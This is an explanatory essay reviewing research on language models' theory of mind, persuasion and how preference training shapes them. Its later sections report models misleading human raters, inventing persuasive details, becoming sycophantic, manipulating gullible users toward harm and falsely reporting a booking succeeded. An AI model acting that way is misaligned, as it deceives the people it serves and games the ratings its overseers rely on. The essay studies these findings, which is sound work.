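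A similar study found much smaller losses when users only added details. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, gave GPT 5.5 school mathematics problems that it solved 99% of the time when they arrived in one message. When the user held back details and supplied them in two later turns, it still solved 96%. It solved 97% when the user corrected details, 87.5% when the user moved from one task to a related one, and 80.5% when one conversation included all three kinds of change. On realistic software repairs, the same mixture of changes lowered GPT 5.5's score from 86% to 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 86% to 84%, but GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero. GPT 5.1 often reached its limit of 100 actions per turn before it had finished.

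Tack and colleagues also separated knowing what the user wants from acting on it. After each turn, they asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current aim. It was right at least 96% of the time when the user had added or corrected details, but only 82% of the time after two changes of task. In another test, on database queries where the user changed task, they restated the correct aim for GPT 5.5 at every turn. Its accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the request came in a single message. Restating the aim closed two thirds of the gap, so most of the loss in that test came from losing track of the aim. The rest occurred even though the model had been given the correct aim.

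Developers can fix part of this through training. *Found in Conversation* (2026) raised the accuracy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 71.7% on tasks split across turns. But all of these tasks are easier than the tenant's in one way, because the simulated user knows exactly what they want and has stated all of it by the end. The model only has to keep track of what the user has said.

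### When users can correct a misreading

If the tenant gets the wrong letter, she can reply, "Friendlier, please. I want to renew my lease." That takes her ten seconds, and the second draft may be what she needs. On this view, misreading a user in a chat does little harm, and a model that guesses, then revises if the user complains, is better than one that starts by asking a list of questions.

The tests above probably make misreadings look more damaging than they are. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users in Laban and colleagues' experiment never correct a model's wrong assumptions. A real person who reads "three hours" might say at once that the snowballs are melting. But Laban and colleagues argue that their simulation is too easy for the models, because the simulated user always supplies all the necessary information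 eventually. Settling the matter would require timing real users as they correct real mistakes, which neither study did.

Questions also take up the user's time. Qian and colleagues rarely saw a model ask too many, but a real shopper might well have left before GPT-5.2's twentieth question. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how bad a wrong guess would be. If answering the question takes the tenant 10 seconds and repairing a bad draft takes her 60, asking saves time only when the chatbot would guess wrongly more than one time in six. This assumes that her answer tells the chatbot what she wants. If she can't answer, she loses the 10 seconds and the chatbot's guess is no better.

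For a mistake to be easy to correct, the user also has to notice it. The tenant will probably notice, because she knows about her lease. Someone who asks for help with a pension may get a fluent answer to a slightly different question and never find out, because they were asking about things they didn't know.

Persuasion can make a misunderstanding harder to notice. Suppose the tenant hesitates and the chatbot defends its letter, explaining at length that landlords respond to deadlines and that a written record protects her. All of this may be true, and the length alone may make her more confident, as it did for the people Steyvers and colleagues tested. She could come to believe that the firm letter suits her and might rate the conversation highly, and nobody reading the rating would know that the chatbot had misunderstood her. People with half-formed preferences are most vulnerable, since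 they have little to compare the chatbot's argument with. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

Misreadings do even more harm when a model acts for the user. A personal agent with access to the tenant's email could send the letter itself. If undoing the damage took an hour of phone calls, asking her a ten-second question first would be worthwhile even if the agent misread her only once in 360 times. An agent that applied the chatbot's standard, asking only when it was likely to be wrong more than one time in six, would make many mistakes that take an hour to fix.

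Agents have so far been only moderately good at choosing as their users would. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.4 made the same choice as the person they represented 71–74% of the time, depending on how their instructions were written. When people's stated preferences conflicted with their past choices, agents running on Claude were more likely than those running on GPT to follow the stated preferences, so two agents with the same information could make different decisions for the same user.

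Some of these mismatches reflect people's own inconsistency. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which simulations of individuals matched their survey answers 72.8% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only 79.5% of the time.

In their own experiment, Ye and colleagues built AI "twins" of 710 people who had met strangers on video calls. Each twin was a mid-sized open model given a profile of the person and excerpts from that person's other calls. Pairs of twins then held their own versions of first meetings between the real people. These conversations were realistic enough to help a model estimate how well each pair would get on. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.28 with how much the two people had actually liked each other, compared with 0.32 when the model read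 the real calls.

The twins were much worse at judging people as their owners would. Asked which of two people had liked the other more, they were right in only 53–54% of pairs, which could be chance. Predictions based on each person's average rating of earlier partners were right in 56%. Training the twins to sound more like their owners didn't help, and in a later round made the predictions worse. A user who heard such a twin talk might well trust it to choose whom to meet, even though it showed almost no sign of sharing the user's taste in people.

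## Experiments that test both skills in the same setting

Few experiments make persuasion depend on understanding. Moore and colleagues designed a game called MindGames to do this. A persuader who doesn't find out what the other player knows and wants will almost always lose.

Two players discuss three policy proposals by typing messages. Each proposal would increase, decrease or not affect each of three things, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and has to get the other player, called the target, to choose one particular proposal. The target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of the three things, and may not share the persuader's preferences.

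At the start, the target lacks four facts and prefers a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. If the target learns a particular two of the facts, it switches to the persuader's proposal. If it learns all four, it switches to the third proposal, which the persuader doesn't want either. To win, the persuader has to reveal those two facts and withhold the other two.

### A worked example

Moore and colleagues' example uses AI policy proposals that affect the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The target likes all three outcomes and initially prefers Proposal C, but the persuader wants Proposal A. The four facts marked "unknown" in the table are the ones the target lacks in the example. The other five are invented to fit the example.

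| Effect on | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and control | None | None | Decrease (unknown) |
| Development speed | Increase (unknown) | Increase (unknown) | Increase |
| Public trust | None | Increase (unknown) | None |

The target gives a proposal one point for each increase and subtracts one for each decrease. Based on the five facts it knows, C scores 1 and the others score 0, so it prefers C. Suppose the persuader reveals that A would speed up development and that C would reduce safety. A rises to 1, C falls to 0, and the target switches to A. But if the persuader also reveals what B would do for speed and trust, B rises to 2 and the target chooses B.

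Revealing everything therefore fails, and so does only praising A. If the target learns only that A would speed up development, A ties with C and the target keeps its earlier choice. The right facts to reveal also depend on the target's preferences, because a target who disliked fast development would count the same fact against A.

The persuader plays under one of two conditions. In the revealed condition, the persuader can see which facts the target knows and what the target likes. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to find this out.

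### Winning by luck

A persuader could also win by revealing facts at random. Suppose it reveals n facts, drawing each one from all nine, so that it may repeat itself. Moore and colleagues give its chance of winning as:

P = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first part, (7/9)^n, is the chance that none of the n draws is one of the two facts the persuader should withhold. The part in brackets is the chance that both useful facts turn up when every draw comes from the other seven. Each of the two useful facts has a (6/7)^n chance of not turning up, so the formula subtracts this twice. That double-counts the cases where both are missing, so the formula adds their probability, (5/7)^n, back once.

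The chance of winning is about 2.5% with two draws, peaks at 7.5% with six, and falls to 3.4% with 12. A persuader who reveals few facts rarely includes both useful ones, and one who reveals many usually includes a harmful one.

### One model against three kinds of target

The target in the first experiment was a bot that always chose the proposal that scored highest on the facts it had. It accepted every fact the persuader gave it and answered questions truthfully, but never volunteered information. Flattery and emotional appeals had no effect on it. The persuaders were 124 people and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025 trained to reason at length before answering. People and o3 each played about 200 games per condition.

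In the second experiment, the targets were people. The researchers told them what to like and dislike, and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those preferences. In the third, targets kept their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey beforehand. The researchers didn't tell these targets whether they were talking to a person or to o3.

| Target | Persuader | Won, hidden (%) | Won, revealed (%) |
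|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 6 | 65 |
| Bot | People | 29 | 22 |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51 | 66 |
| Person with assigned values | People | 34 | 35 |
| Person with their own values | o3 | 43 | 94 |
| Person with their own values | People | 37 | 54 |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the bot knew and liked, and people won almost five times as often. When o3 could see this information, it won about three times as often as people did. Against human targets, o3 was ahead in both conditions, but its leads were statistically significant only in the revealed condition.

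Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can be good at persuasion without being good at planning theory of mind. The model o3 failed at a game that could be won only by finding out what the target thought and acting on it, but it persuaded human targets at least as often as people did.

The human results come from far fewer games than the researchers collected. They dropped every game in which the target's first choice, made before the conversation, didn't match the one predicted from the target's knowledge and values. This was reasonable because such a target might already have wanted the persuader's proposal, but it removed half of the completed games in the second experiment and 61% in the third. In the third experiment's revealed condition, it removed 65 of o3's 83 games.

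The 94% is therefore 17 wins out of 18. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 99%, and the uncertainty is wider still because one target could play several games. When the researchers put the dropped games back, o3 still beat people in the revealed condition of both experiments, and it now also beat them in the hidden condition of the third. But in the third experiment, o3's gain from seeing the targets' values became small enough that it could be due to chance. It is fairly safe to say that o3 persuaded human targets at least as well as ordinary online participants did, but how much it gained from seeing the targets' values is much less certain.

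### How o3 won people over

Moore and colleagues counted how often persuaders asked what the target knew or wanted, and how many of the game's facts they revealed. These are the averages per game in the hidden condition.

| Target | Persuader | Questions asked | Facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Bot | People | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
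| Person with assigned values | People | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Person with their own values | o3 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Person with their own values | People | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Against the bot, people asked more than they revealed, and they revealed close to the two facts they needed. o3 revealed about twice as many and won 6% of the time, while a persuader who picked five facts at random would win about 7% of the time.

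With human targets, o3 almost stopped asking questions but still won about half of its games. This may be because people volunteer information. For example, a target who asks what Plan A would do for technological progress shows that they don't know this and probably care about it, so the persuader doesn't need to ask.

To test this explanation, the researchers worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as each human target. If o3 had picked the right facts based on what people volunteered, those facts should have convinced the bot too. In the hidden condition with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of the people, but the facts it revealed would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of the games. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%. So the human persuaders weren't winning by choosing facts carefully either, although people had sometimes won that way against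 the bot.

Ties explain some of the difference. When two proposals score the same, the bot keeps its earlier choice, but a person may switch to please the other player. In the second experiment, targets chose what the bot would have chosen in 61% of games, and something equally good, given what they knew, in another 20%. In the remaining 19%, the target's choice was better than the bot's when judged on all nine facts. Targets were almost never talked into something worse than the bot would have chosen. This is possible because the persuader's proposal can be better for the target than the target's first choice, as A is better than C in the worked example.

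The published conversations suggest that o3 may also have persuaded people by inventing details. The game specifies only whether each effect is an increase, a decrease or no change. But o3 told one target, who wanted to know how an ocean energy proposal would help marine life, that the turbines would turn slowly behind shields and that 2% of revenue would restore kelp beds and coral. It told another, who was choosing a school lunch menu, that extra options would add 15–20% to food waste. Against the bot, o3 also claimed that one effect was about three times as large as the others, but the bot counts only the direction of an effect. These conversations are examples, so they don't show how often o3 invented details or how much the inventions helped.

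Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding people with information, which would fit the link between information density and persuasion in conversations about policy. But across the games in their data, revealing more of the nine facts wasn't associated with more wins, and in the second experiment longer messages were associated with fewer. They didn't count anything o3 made up, such as the kelp beds, so the total number of claims may still have mattered.

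### Finding out and working out

In MindGames, a persuader must get the target to reveal what it knows and wants, and work out which facts will then change its choice. The revealed condition leaves only the second task, and o3 was far better at it than people were. Its trouble in the hidden condition therefore seems to be with getting the target to reveal that information.

The first version of the study supports this. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, against the same kind of bot. It won 78% of games with the bot's beliefs revealed and about 20% with them hidden. The researchers then changed the instructions for the hidden condition in several ways:

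- A hint that it might help to ask about the target's preferences brought no clear improvement.
- An example of a successful game, in which the persuader asked questions and then revealed only the right facts, raised o1-preview's success to 60%.
- A menu that made it choose on every turn between asking and revealing raised its success to 80%, about the same as in the revealed condition.

Each of these variants had only 20 games, so the true rate behind the 80% could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Even 58% would be a large improvement. Evidently o1-preview could ask useful questions and use the answers, but it rarely asked on its own.

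Moore and colleagues argue that this is still a failure of theory of mind, because a persuader who thinks of the other player as having their own knowledge and wishes will see the need to ask. The menu listed asking as one of the two things worth doing, so it gave o1-preview part of the answer. But a reluctance to ask could also be a conversational habit. Su and Cardie found that models which recognised a factual question as ambiguous still answered it instead of asking what the user meant, and Moore and colleagues' persuaders may have behaved the same way.

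GPT-4o and two Llama models asked more questions under these variants, in some cases asking about everything the bot knew and wanted in every game, but they didn't win more often. Their main obstacle was working out what to do with the information. They also won 20% of games or fewer in the revealed condition.

A lack of questions doesn't explain o3's 6% either, because it asked nearly five per game. The timing of its questions may matter more. In one published game, o3 revealed four facts in its first message, including that its proposal would speed up development and increase public trust. It didn't ask how the bot felt about speed and trust until its fourth message, and the bot disliked both. A persuader can't take back a fact, so asking after revealing the facts helps much less than asking before. In the 2025 study, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared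 with 0.5 for people. People had won none of their games after one message, 20% after three and 29% after eight. The models won about as often with one message as with eight, so continuing the conversation helped them very little.

The bot may also have been an unusually hard partner for a language model. Models learn from human conversation, in which people tend to volunteer whatever seems relevant, and this bot volunteered nothing. It also misunderstood some messages, because it relied on GPT-4o to detect when a persuader had revealed a fact. In a sample of messages from all three experiments, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 in which a human rater found a revealed fact. But the bot answered every question it recognised fully and truthfully, which is more than many real listeners would do. Since o3 won 65% of its revealed games against the same bot, misunderstood messages can't account for much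 of the gap.

### Changing beliefs without talking

A newer model has done very well at the working-out step. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models and people to give certain characters specified beliefs by moving characters and objects between rooms. For example, the goal might be for Olivia to end up in the cafeteria, believing the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception while she can't see it.

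This reverses the Sally test, because the player has to arrange events so that a character like Sally looks in the wrong place. The harder goals combined up to three such beliefs or involved what one character thinks another believes.

The experiment had 600 tasks, with 120 goals in each of five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people did 15 tasks each. For every task, the researchers also wrote an ordinary story in which the goal comes about, and asked the models what the characters believed at the end. Models passed a story only if they answered every question about it correctly.

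| | Creating false beliefs (%) | Creating true beliefs (%) | Answering questions about false beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 88 | 77 |
| People | 55 | 89 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 64 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 77 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 69 | 84 |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, completed about 80% of the tasks overall and was the only model to beat people. Its lead came entirely from the false-belief tasks, since it and the human participants did equally well on the true-belief tasks. The true-belief tasks are a weak test, because a player can often succeed by putting everything in the right place while everyone watches. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completed 86% of the true-belief tasks but none of the false-belief ones.

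The last column shows that a model's skill at answering questions about beliefs poorly predicts its skill at acting on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than GPT-5 at saying what the characters believed but completed fewer than half as many of the false-belief tasks. Several older models also had trouble using what they could infer about other people, but GPT-5 was about as good here at creating false beliefs as at answering questions about them.

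Slater and colleagues also report that GPT-5's success rate varied more between settings than people's did. It typically differed from its average by about 5 percentage points, compared with 1 for people. They suggest that models may rely more on the wording of a task. But each setting had only 120 tasks, so chance alone would typically shift a success rate of 80% by about 3.7 points, and sometimes by 7 or more. The difference is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 depends on the setting more than people do.

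The human score may be a little low. The participants were online workers who had one attempt at each task. They did so badly in a text-only trial that the researchers built them a visual version in which they could drag characters between rooms. People with more practice or more at stake might do better.

GPT-5's success is consistent with o3's failure in MindGames, because GPT-5's tasks resemble the revealed condition. The player knows from the start what every character has seen, characters go wherever the player sends them, and the player doesn't have to discover what anyone wants. So the study shows that a newer model can plan how to change beliefs it already knows about. Neither study tested a model newer than o3 on finding out what a target thinks.

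That step may not be hard to teach. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a small model, trained to persuade, that asked about the listener's concerns or priorities in about 80% of its opening messages. o3 did the opposite in its opening in the published game. The small model's success in learning to ask suggests that larger models don't fail to ask because they lack the ability.

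### Association or cause

Moore and colleagues explain the difference between o3 and people by distinguishing two kinds of theory of mind. Associative theory of mind means predicting behaviour from cues that tend to go with it, while causal theory of mind means understanding beliefs and desires as the causes of behaviour.

Suppose a shop assistant notices that customers who check a coat's price tag twice usually leave without buying it. She can use this association to predict who will leave. If she also understands that they leave because they think the coat costs too much, she can work out that mentioning a discount might keep them in the shop, even if she has never tried it. Planning theory of mind needs this causal understanding, because a persuader has to predict what would happen if the listener believed something new.

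Moore and colleagues argue that people have both kinds and o3 has only the associative kind. They point out that o3 did well when it could match the target's preferences to facts it was given and badly when it had to identify what information it lacked. Its behaviour also changed less between conditions than people's did. People asked 6.1 questions per game when the bot's beliefs were hidden and 3.4 when they were revealed, while o3 asked 4.7 and 3.3.

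The results in the revealed condition are hard to fit into this account. To win, o3 had to work out how a target would choose if it learned two new facts and not two others. o3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because a program generated the games from random combinations of facts and preferences. Moore and colleagues reply that o3 could win with one general rule, that targets pick whatever suits their preferences best. But a persuader that applies this rule to beliefs the target doesn't hold yet is treating beliefs as causes of choices, if only in a simple way.

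The human results don't show causal understanding very clearly either. People won only 29% of the hidden games, though some never won and a few won every time. They did no better when they could see the target's beliefs, but the researchers had to rerun those games later because of an error, so the two groups didn't play at the same time. Moore and colleagues think that many participants struggled to take in the instructions and keep track of up to 17 pieces of information. This is plausible, but it means that a low score can have causes other than a poor grasp of minds, which could be true of o3 as well.

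The researchers acknowledge that limits on planning, memory or keeping track of the information it had could also have produced o3's pattern of results. Deciding between these explanations requires examining a model's internal workings, and such work has begun on simpler tests. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes success on one of these tests to mechanisms that aren't specific to reasoning about minds.

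Which kind of theory of mind o3 has may not matter much for persuasion. The human persuaders stopped asking many questions once the target was a person instead of the bot, and they won more often. Moore and colleagues think careful planning helps mainly with listeners who weigh each argument closely. They expect people to beat models like o3 at persuading such listeners, but they haven't yet tested this.

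The targets in MindGames also have much simpler minds than real people. Each target's mind consists of five known facts and three likes or dislikes, so a persuader who has learned these knows everything about the target. In *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) argue that two people with the same beliefs and desires may need different reasons to change their minds, because their experiences affect what they find believable and relevant. For example, a mother might oppose a later school start because of her shifts at work, and a father because his daughter would miss swimming practice. They could give the same answers to every question in MindGames, but an argument about after-school sport would matter only to the father. A persuader could do well in the hidden condition and still miss such reasons.

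### Picking the reply that worked

Real arguments contain reasons of this kind. Zamani and colleagues built their benchmark, PerSo, from 200 real ChangeMyView threads. One of its tasks is to pick which of two comments changed the original poster's mind.

The best model, Qwen-3.5-397B, picked the right comment 76% of the time. Three students took the same test and averaged 60%, with the best scoring 75%. But each student judged only 20 pairs, so the best student's score on a longer test could plausibly have been anywhere from 53% to 89%. The model's one-point lead is therefore very little evidence that it is better at this task than the best student.

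A model can do fairly well on this test without considering the poster. The comments that changed someone's mind were 56% longer on average, and always picking the longer comment scores 65.5%. Four of the 15 models and settings that Zamani and colleagues tried scored lower. Zamani and colleagues also chose only threads in which the successful comment had more upvotes from other users, so a model could pick correctly by judging which comment most readers would like rather than which would persuade the poster.

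PerSo's other task, forecasting the poster's belief, emotion and intent, depends more on the individual. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model at this task, trailed the best of the three students on all three forecasts but scored 13 points above the students' average on belief. It was 11.5 points above their average at picking persuasive comments. These leads are similar, so PerSo gives no sign that models are much better at recognising persuasive comments than at predicting beliefs, or vice versa.

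A model may be able to pick the better of two replies but not write one as good, or write persuasively but judge other people's arguments poorly. Zamani and colleagues say that their test covers only the choice between replies, and that the scores don't show whether a model uses its prediction of the poster's reaction when it chooses.

If models did use those predictions, the ones that forecast reactions better should usually pick comments better too. This was roughly true within most model families. The exception was DeepSeek, whose newest version, V4-Pro, forecast reactions best of the three versions tested but was worst at picking comments, at 62% compared with 69% for V3.2. Zamani and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can get better at one skill without getting better at the other. But with 200 pairs of comments, a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

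## How training shapes each skill

A new version of a model could improve at persuading people but not at understanding them if its training rewarded persuasion more. Developers train a model in stages, and each stage rewards something different.

### What predicting text teaches

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in texts that people have written. These texts include newspaper columns, sales pitches, court judgments and forum arguments, so a model that predicts them well learns a huge number of facts and arguments, and the styles in which people present them. This is much of what a persuader needs if making many factual claims persuades people.

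Predicting text also gives some practice at modelling writers. Suppose a forum post begins, "I voted for the new stadium, and I've regretted it ever since." Working out what the writer had hoped the stadium would bring helps to predict the next sentence. But training scores only the predicted words, so a model that guesses the next sentence from the topic alone gets the same score as one that guesses it by working out what the writer hoped for.

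Chatbots are poor at writing what a user would write. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's earlier messages and had them write that person's next one. Another language model judged how hard it was to tell each result from the real message. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B did little better than Qwen3-8B, which is about a fiftieth the size of Qwen3.5-397B. Their messages tended to be long and full of hedges, as a chatbot's answers often are.

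Post-training may change how a model writes more than what it can predict about users. *Intent Speaks Louder*, by Wang and colleagues, reports some figures consistent with this. Llama 3 8B without any post-training came closer to real users' style than GPT-4o did, scoring 0.28 for similarity against 0.14. But it was worse at choosing what kind of message to send, such as a correction or a new request. Its choice matched the real user's 40% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is also a much stronger model, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

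### What a rater's choice rewards

Preference training starts with comparisons in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts the rater's choice. The standard formula, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use in their analysis, is the Bradley-Terry model:

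P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and e is about 2.72. If the scores are equal, raters should pick A half the time. If A scores one point more than B, they should pick it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points more, 88%. These percentages depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change them.

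Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Under ideal conditions, this training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × r), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers.

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the model initially agrees 40% of the time and corrects the user 60% of the time. If agreeing scores one point more than correcting and β is 1, agreeing gets a weight of 0.4 × 2.72, or 1.09, and correcting gets 0.6. After rescaling, the model agrees 64% of the time. If β is 2, it agrees 83% of the time. A modest preference among raters can therefore make the model agree with users much more often.

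The prompt can include everything said so far, but the score usually covers only the next reply and doesn't depend on what the user says afterwards.

### Why a one-turn reward discourages questions

Suppose that 60% of tenants who send a chatbot the message "Help me write to my landlord" want a firm letter and 40% want a friendly one. If the right kind of letter scores 1 and the wrong kind scores 0, a chatbot that has to guess should write the firm letter, which scores 0.6 on average.

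If the chatbot asks what the letter is for, the rater sees a question but no letter and gives it 0.3. Once the tenant answers, though, the chatbot can write the letter she needs. A rater who saw the whole exchange might give it 0.9, slightly less than 1 because the tenant had to answer a question first.

| | Reward for this turn | Reward for the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Write the firm letter | 0.6 | 0.6 |
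| Ask what the letter is for | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Guessing earns 0.3 more reward than asking when the reward covers one turn, and asking earns 0.3 more when it covers the whole conversation. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to do either and β is 10, training on one turn makes it guess 95% of the time, while training on whole conversations makes it ask 95% of the time. Its ability to understand tenants is the same in both cases.

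The numbers are based on the assumption that a wrong letter is final. If the tenant can get it corrected, and a corrected letter earns more than 0.75, guessing is better even over the whole conversation.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on rewards for whole conversations. For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini played a user with a particular goal and continued the conversation for one or more turns. The researchers scored the conversation on whether the result met the user's goal, how much text the user had to read and write, and how engaging another model judged the conversation to be. The reply's reward was the average score across the simulated continuations.

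In one example, a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote one immediately and added unrequested steps, such as deleting common words like "the". The trained model first asked how the user wanted the program to work. The immediate program scored higher when replies were judged only on how helpful each one looked, but the question scored much higher under the whole-conversation reward, as in the tenant's case.

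Wu and colleagues also compared rewards on a writing task. Training on whole conversations worked better than training on single turns, even when the single-turn reward used the same measures of length, engagement and success. This is good evidence that how much of the conversation a reward covers matters in itself.

The gains were small in absolute terms. The trained model solved 16.5% of maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model when it was instructed to ask questions, and the share of working programs rose from 11% to 13%. The researchers report an 18.5% relative improvement, which averages the relative gains on these two tasks with a small gain on the writing task.

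In a later test, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the models. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original. Telling the original model to ask questions worked less well than training it. People took longer with it than with the trained model, and one complained that it asked the same questions "over and over". Someone who used the original model without those instructions complained that it agreed with nearly everything.

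The habit of asking, which the model learned while training on programming, partly carried over to a new task in which it answered questions about a passage. Some of those questions were ambiguous.

| | Asked about ambiguous questions (%) | Asked about clear questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 4 |
| Trained on whole conversations | 53 | 28 |

After training, the model asked clarifying questions much more often and was somewhat better at identifying when one was needed. But if only 10 of every 100 user questions were ambiguous, it would ask for clarification on about 5 of those and about 25 of the 90 clear ones, which many users would find tiresome.

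Simulated users can also spoil this kind of training. In *Intent Speaks Louder*, Wang and colleagues warn that a simulated user may accept an answer that breaks one of its own requirements, which hides the assistant's mistake. If a simulated tenant accepted any letter and only her acceptance counted, guessing would score 1 and asking 0.9, so the training would again teach the chatbot to guess. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing the final result with the user's goal. They can do this because they wrote the goal down beforehand, which real users seldom do.

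### Approval without correctness

Even a rater who judges only one answer may judge it wrongly, and a model can learn to exploit such mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two small models now several generations old. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

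Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. All earned more for correct judgements, and none knew whether an answer came from the model before or after preference training.

The training used three different rewards. For the reading questions, one reward model was trained on people's general preferences between chatbots, and another on judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the researchers lacked enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose simple tests because the students mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

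| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | Wrong answers accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Two simplest programming tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Each kind of training made the models more persuasive but not more accurate. People approved of more answers, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The reading model invented plausible statistics and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't being careless.

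When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flaw was in what the training rewarded, not in reinforcement learning itself. People given more than three minutes would presumably catch more of the errors, since that is very little time for a long passage, but ordinary users often spend less than that on a chatbot's answer.

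### Sycophancy

A rater can also mistake agreement for quality. Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models do this, using factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that accepted the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the replies that accepted the mistake scored higher on average.

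The researchers used these scores to choose among several replies written by a model, keeping the one that scored highest. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on prompts where agreeing scored higher, and rarer on the others.

Reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. Yet a model that had been through full preference training still agreed with false beliefs more often than its earlier version. This may be partly because training changes the rate of agreement most where the model is undecided. In the Great Wall example, a one-point advantage raised agreement from 40% to 64%. If the model had initially agreed only 1% of the time, the same advantage would have raised agreement to less than 3%. Large increases in agreement on a few prompts could therefore outweigh small decreases on many others.

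Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect that training produces more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. They haven't tested this, but chatbot users rate answers to their own prompts when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's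 earlier admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's other tests looked good too. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the favourable results from users. Based on OpenAI's account, the ratings are a likely cause of the sycophancy but not a proven one, because the company changed several things at once.

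A sycophantic model has to detect what the user thinks before it can agree. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, the user states their view outright, so detecting it takes very little understanding. Working out which users will reward flattery could take much more.

### Learning which users to exploit

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on users' approval can teach it to tell users apart (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, the model acted as a therapist for people with a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Most of these users rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. Before each conversation, the model received a description of the user, which implied that those in the minority were gullible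 or too dependent on the chatbot.

Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. Removing the hints about gullibility didn't prevent this, so the model could identify these users by other differences. With so few people affected, its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training.

Filtering the training data could make the behaviour harder to spot. In another set of conversations, the model had to book tickets with a faulty tool, and it learned to tell users that the booking had worked. When the researchers removed conversations that a second model judged harmful, the first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip.

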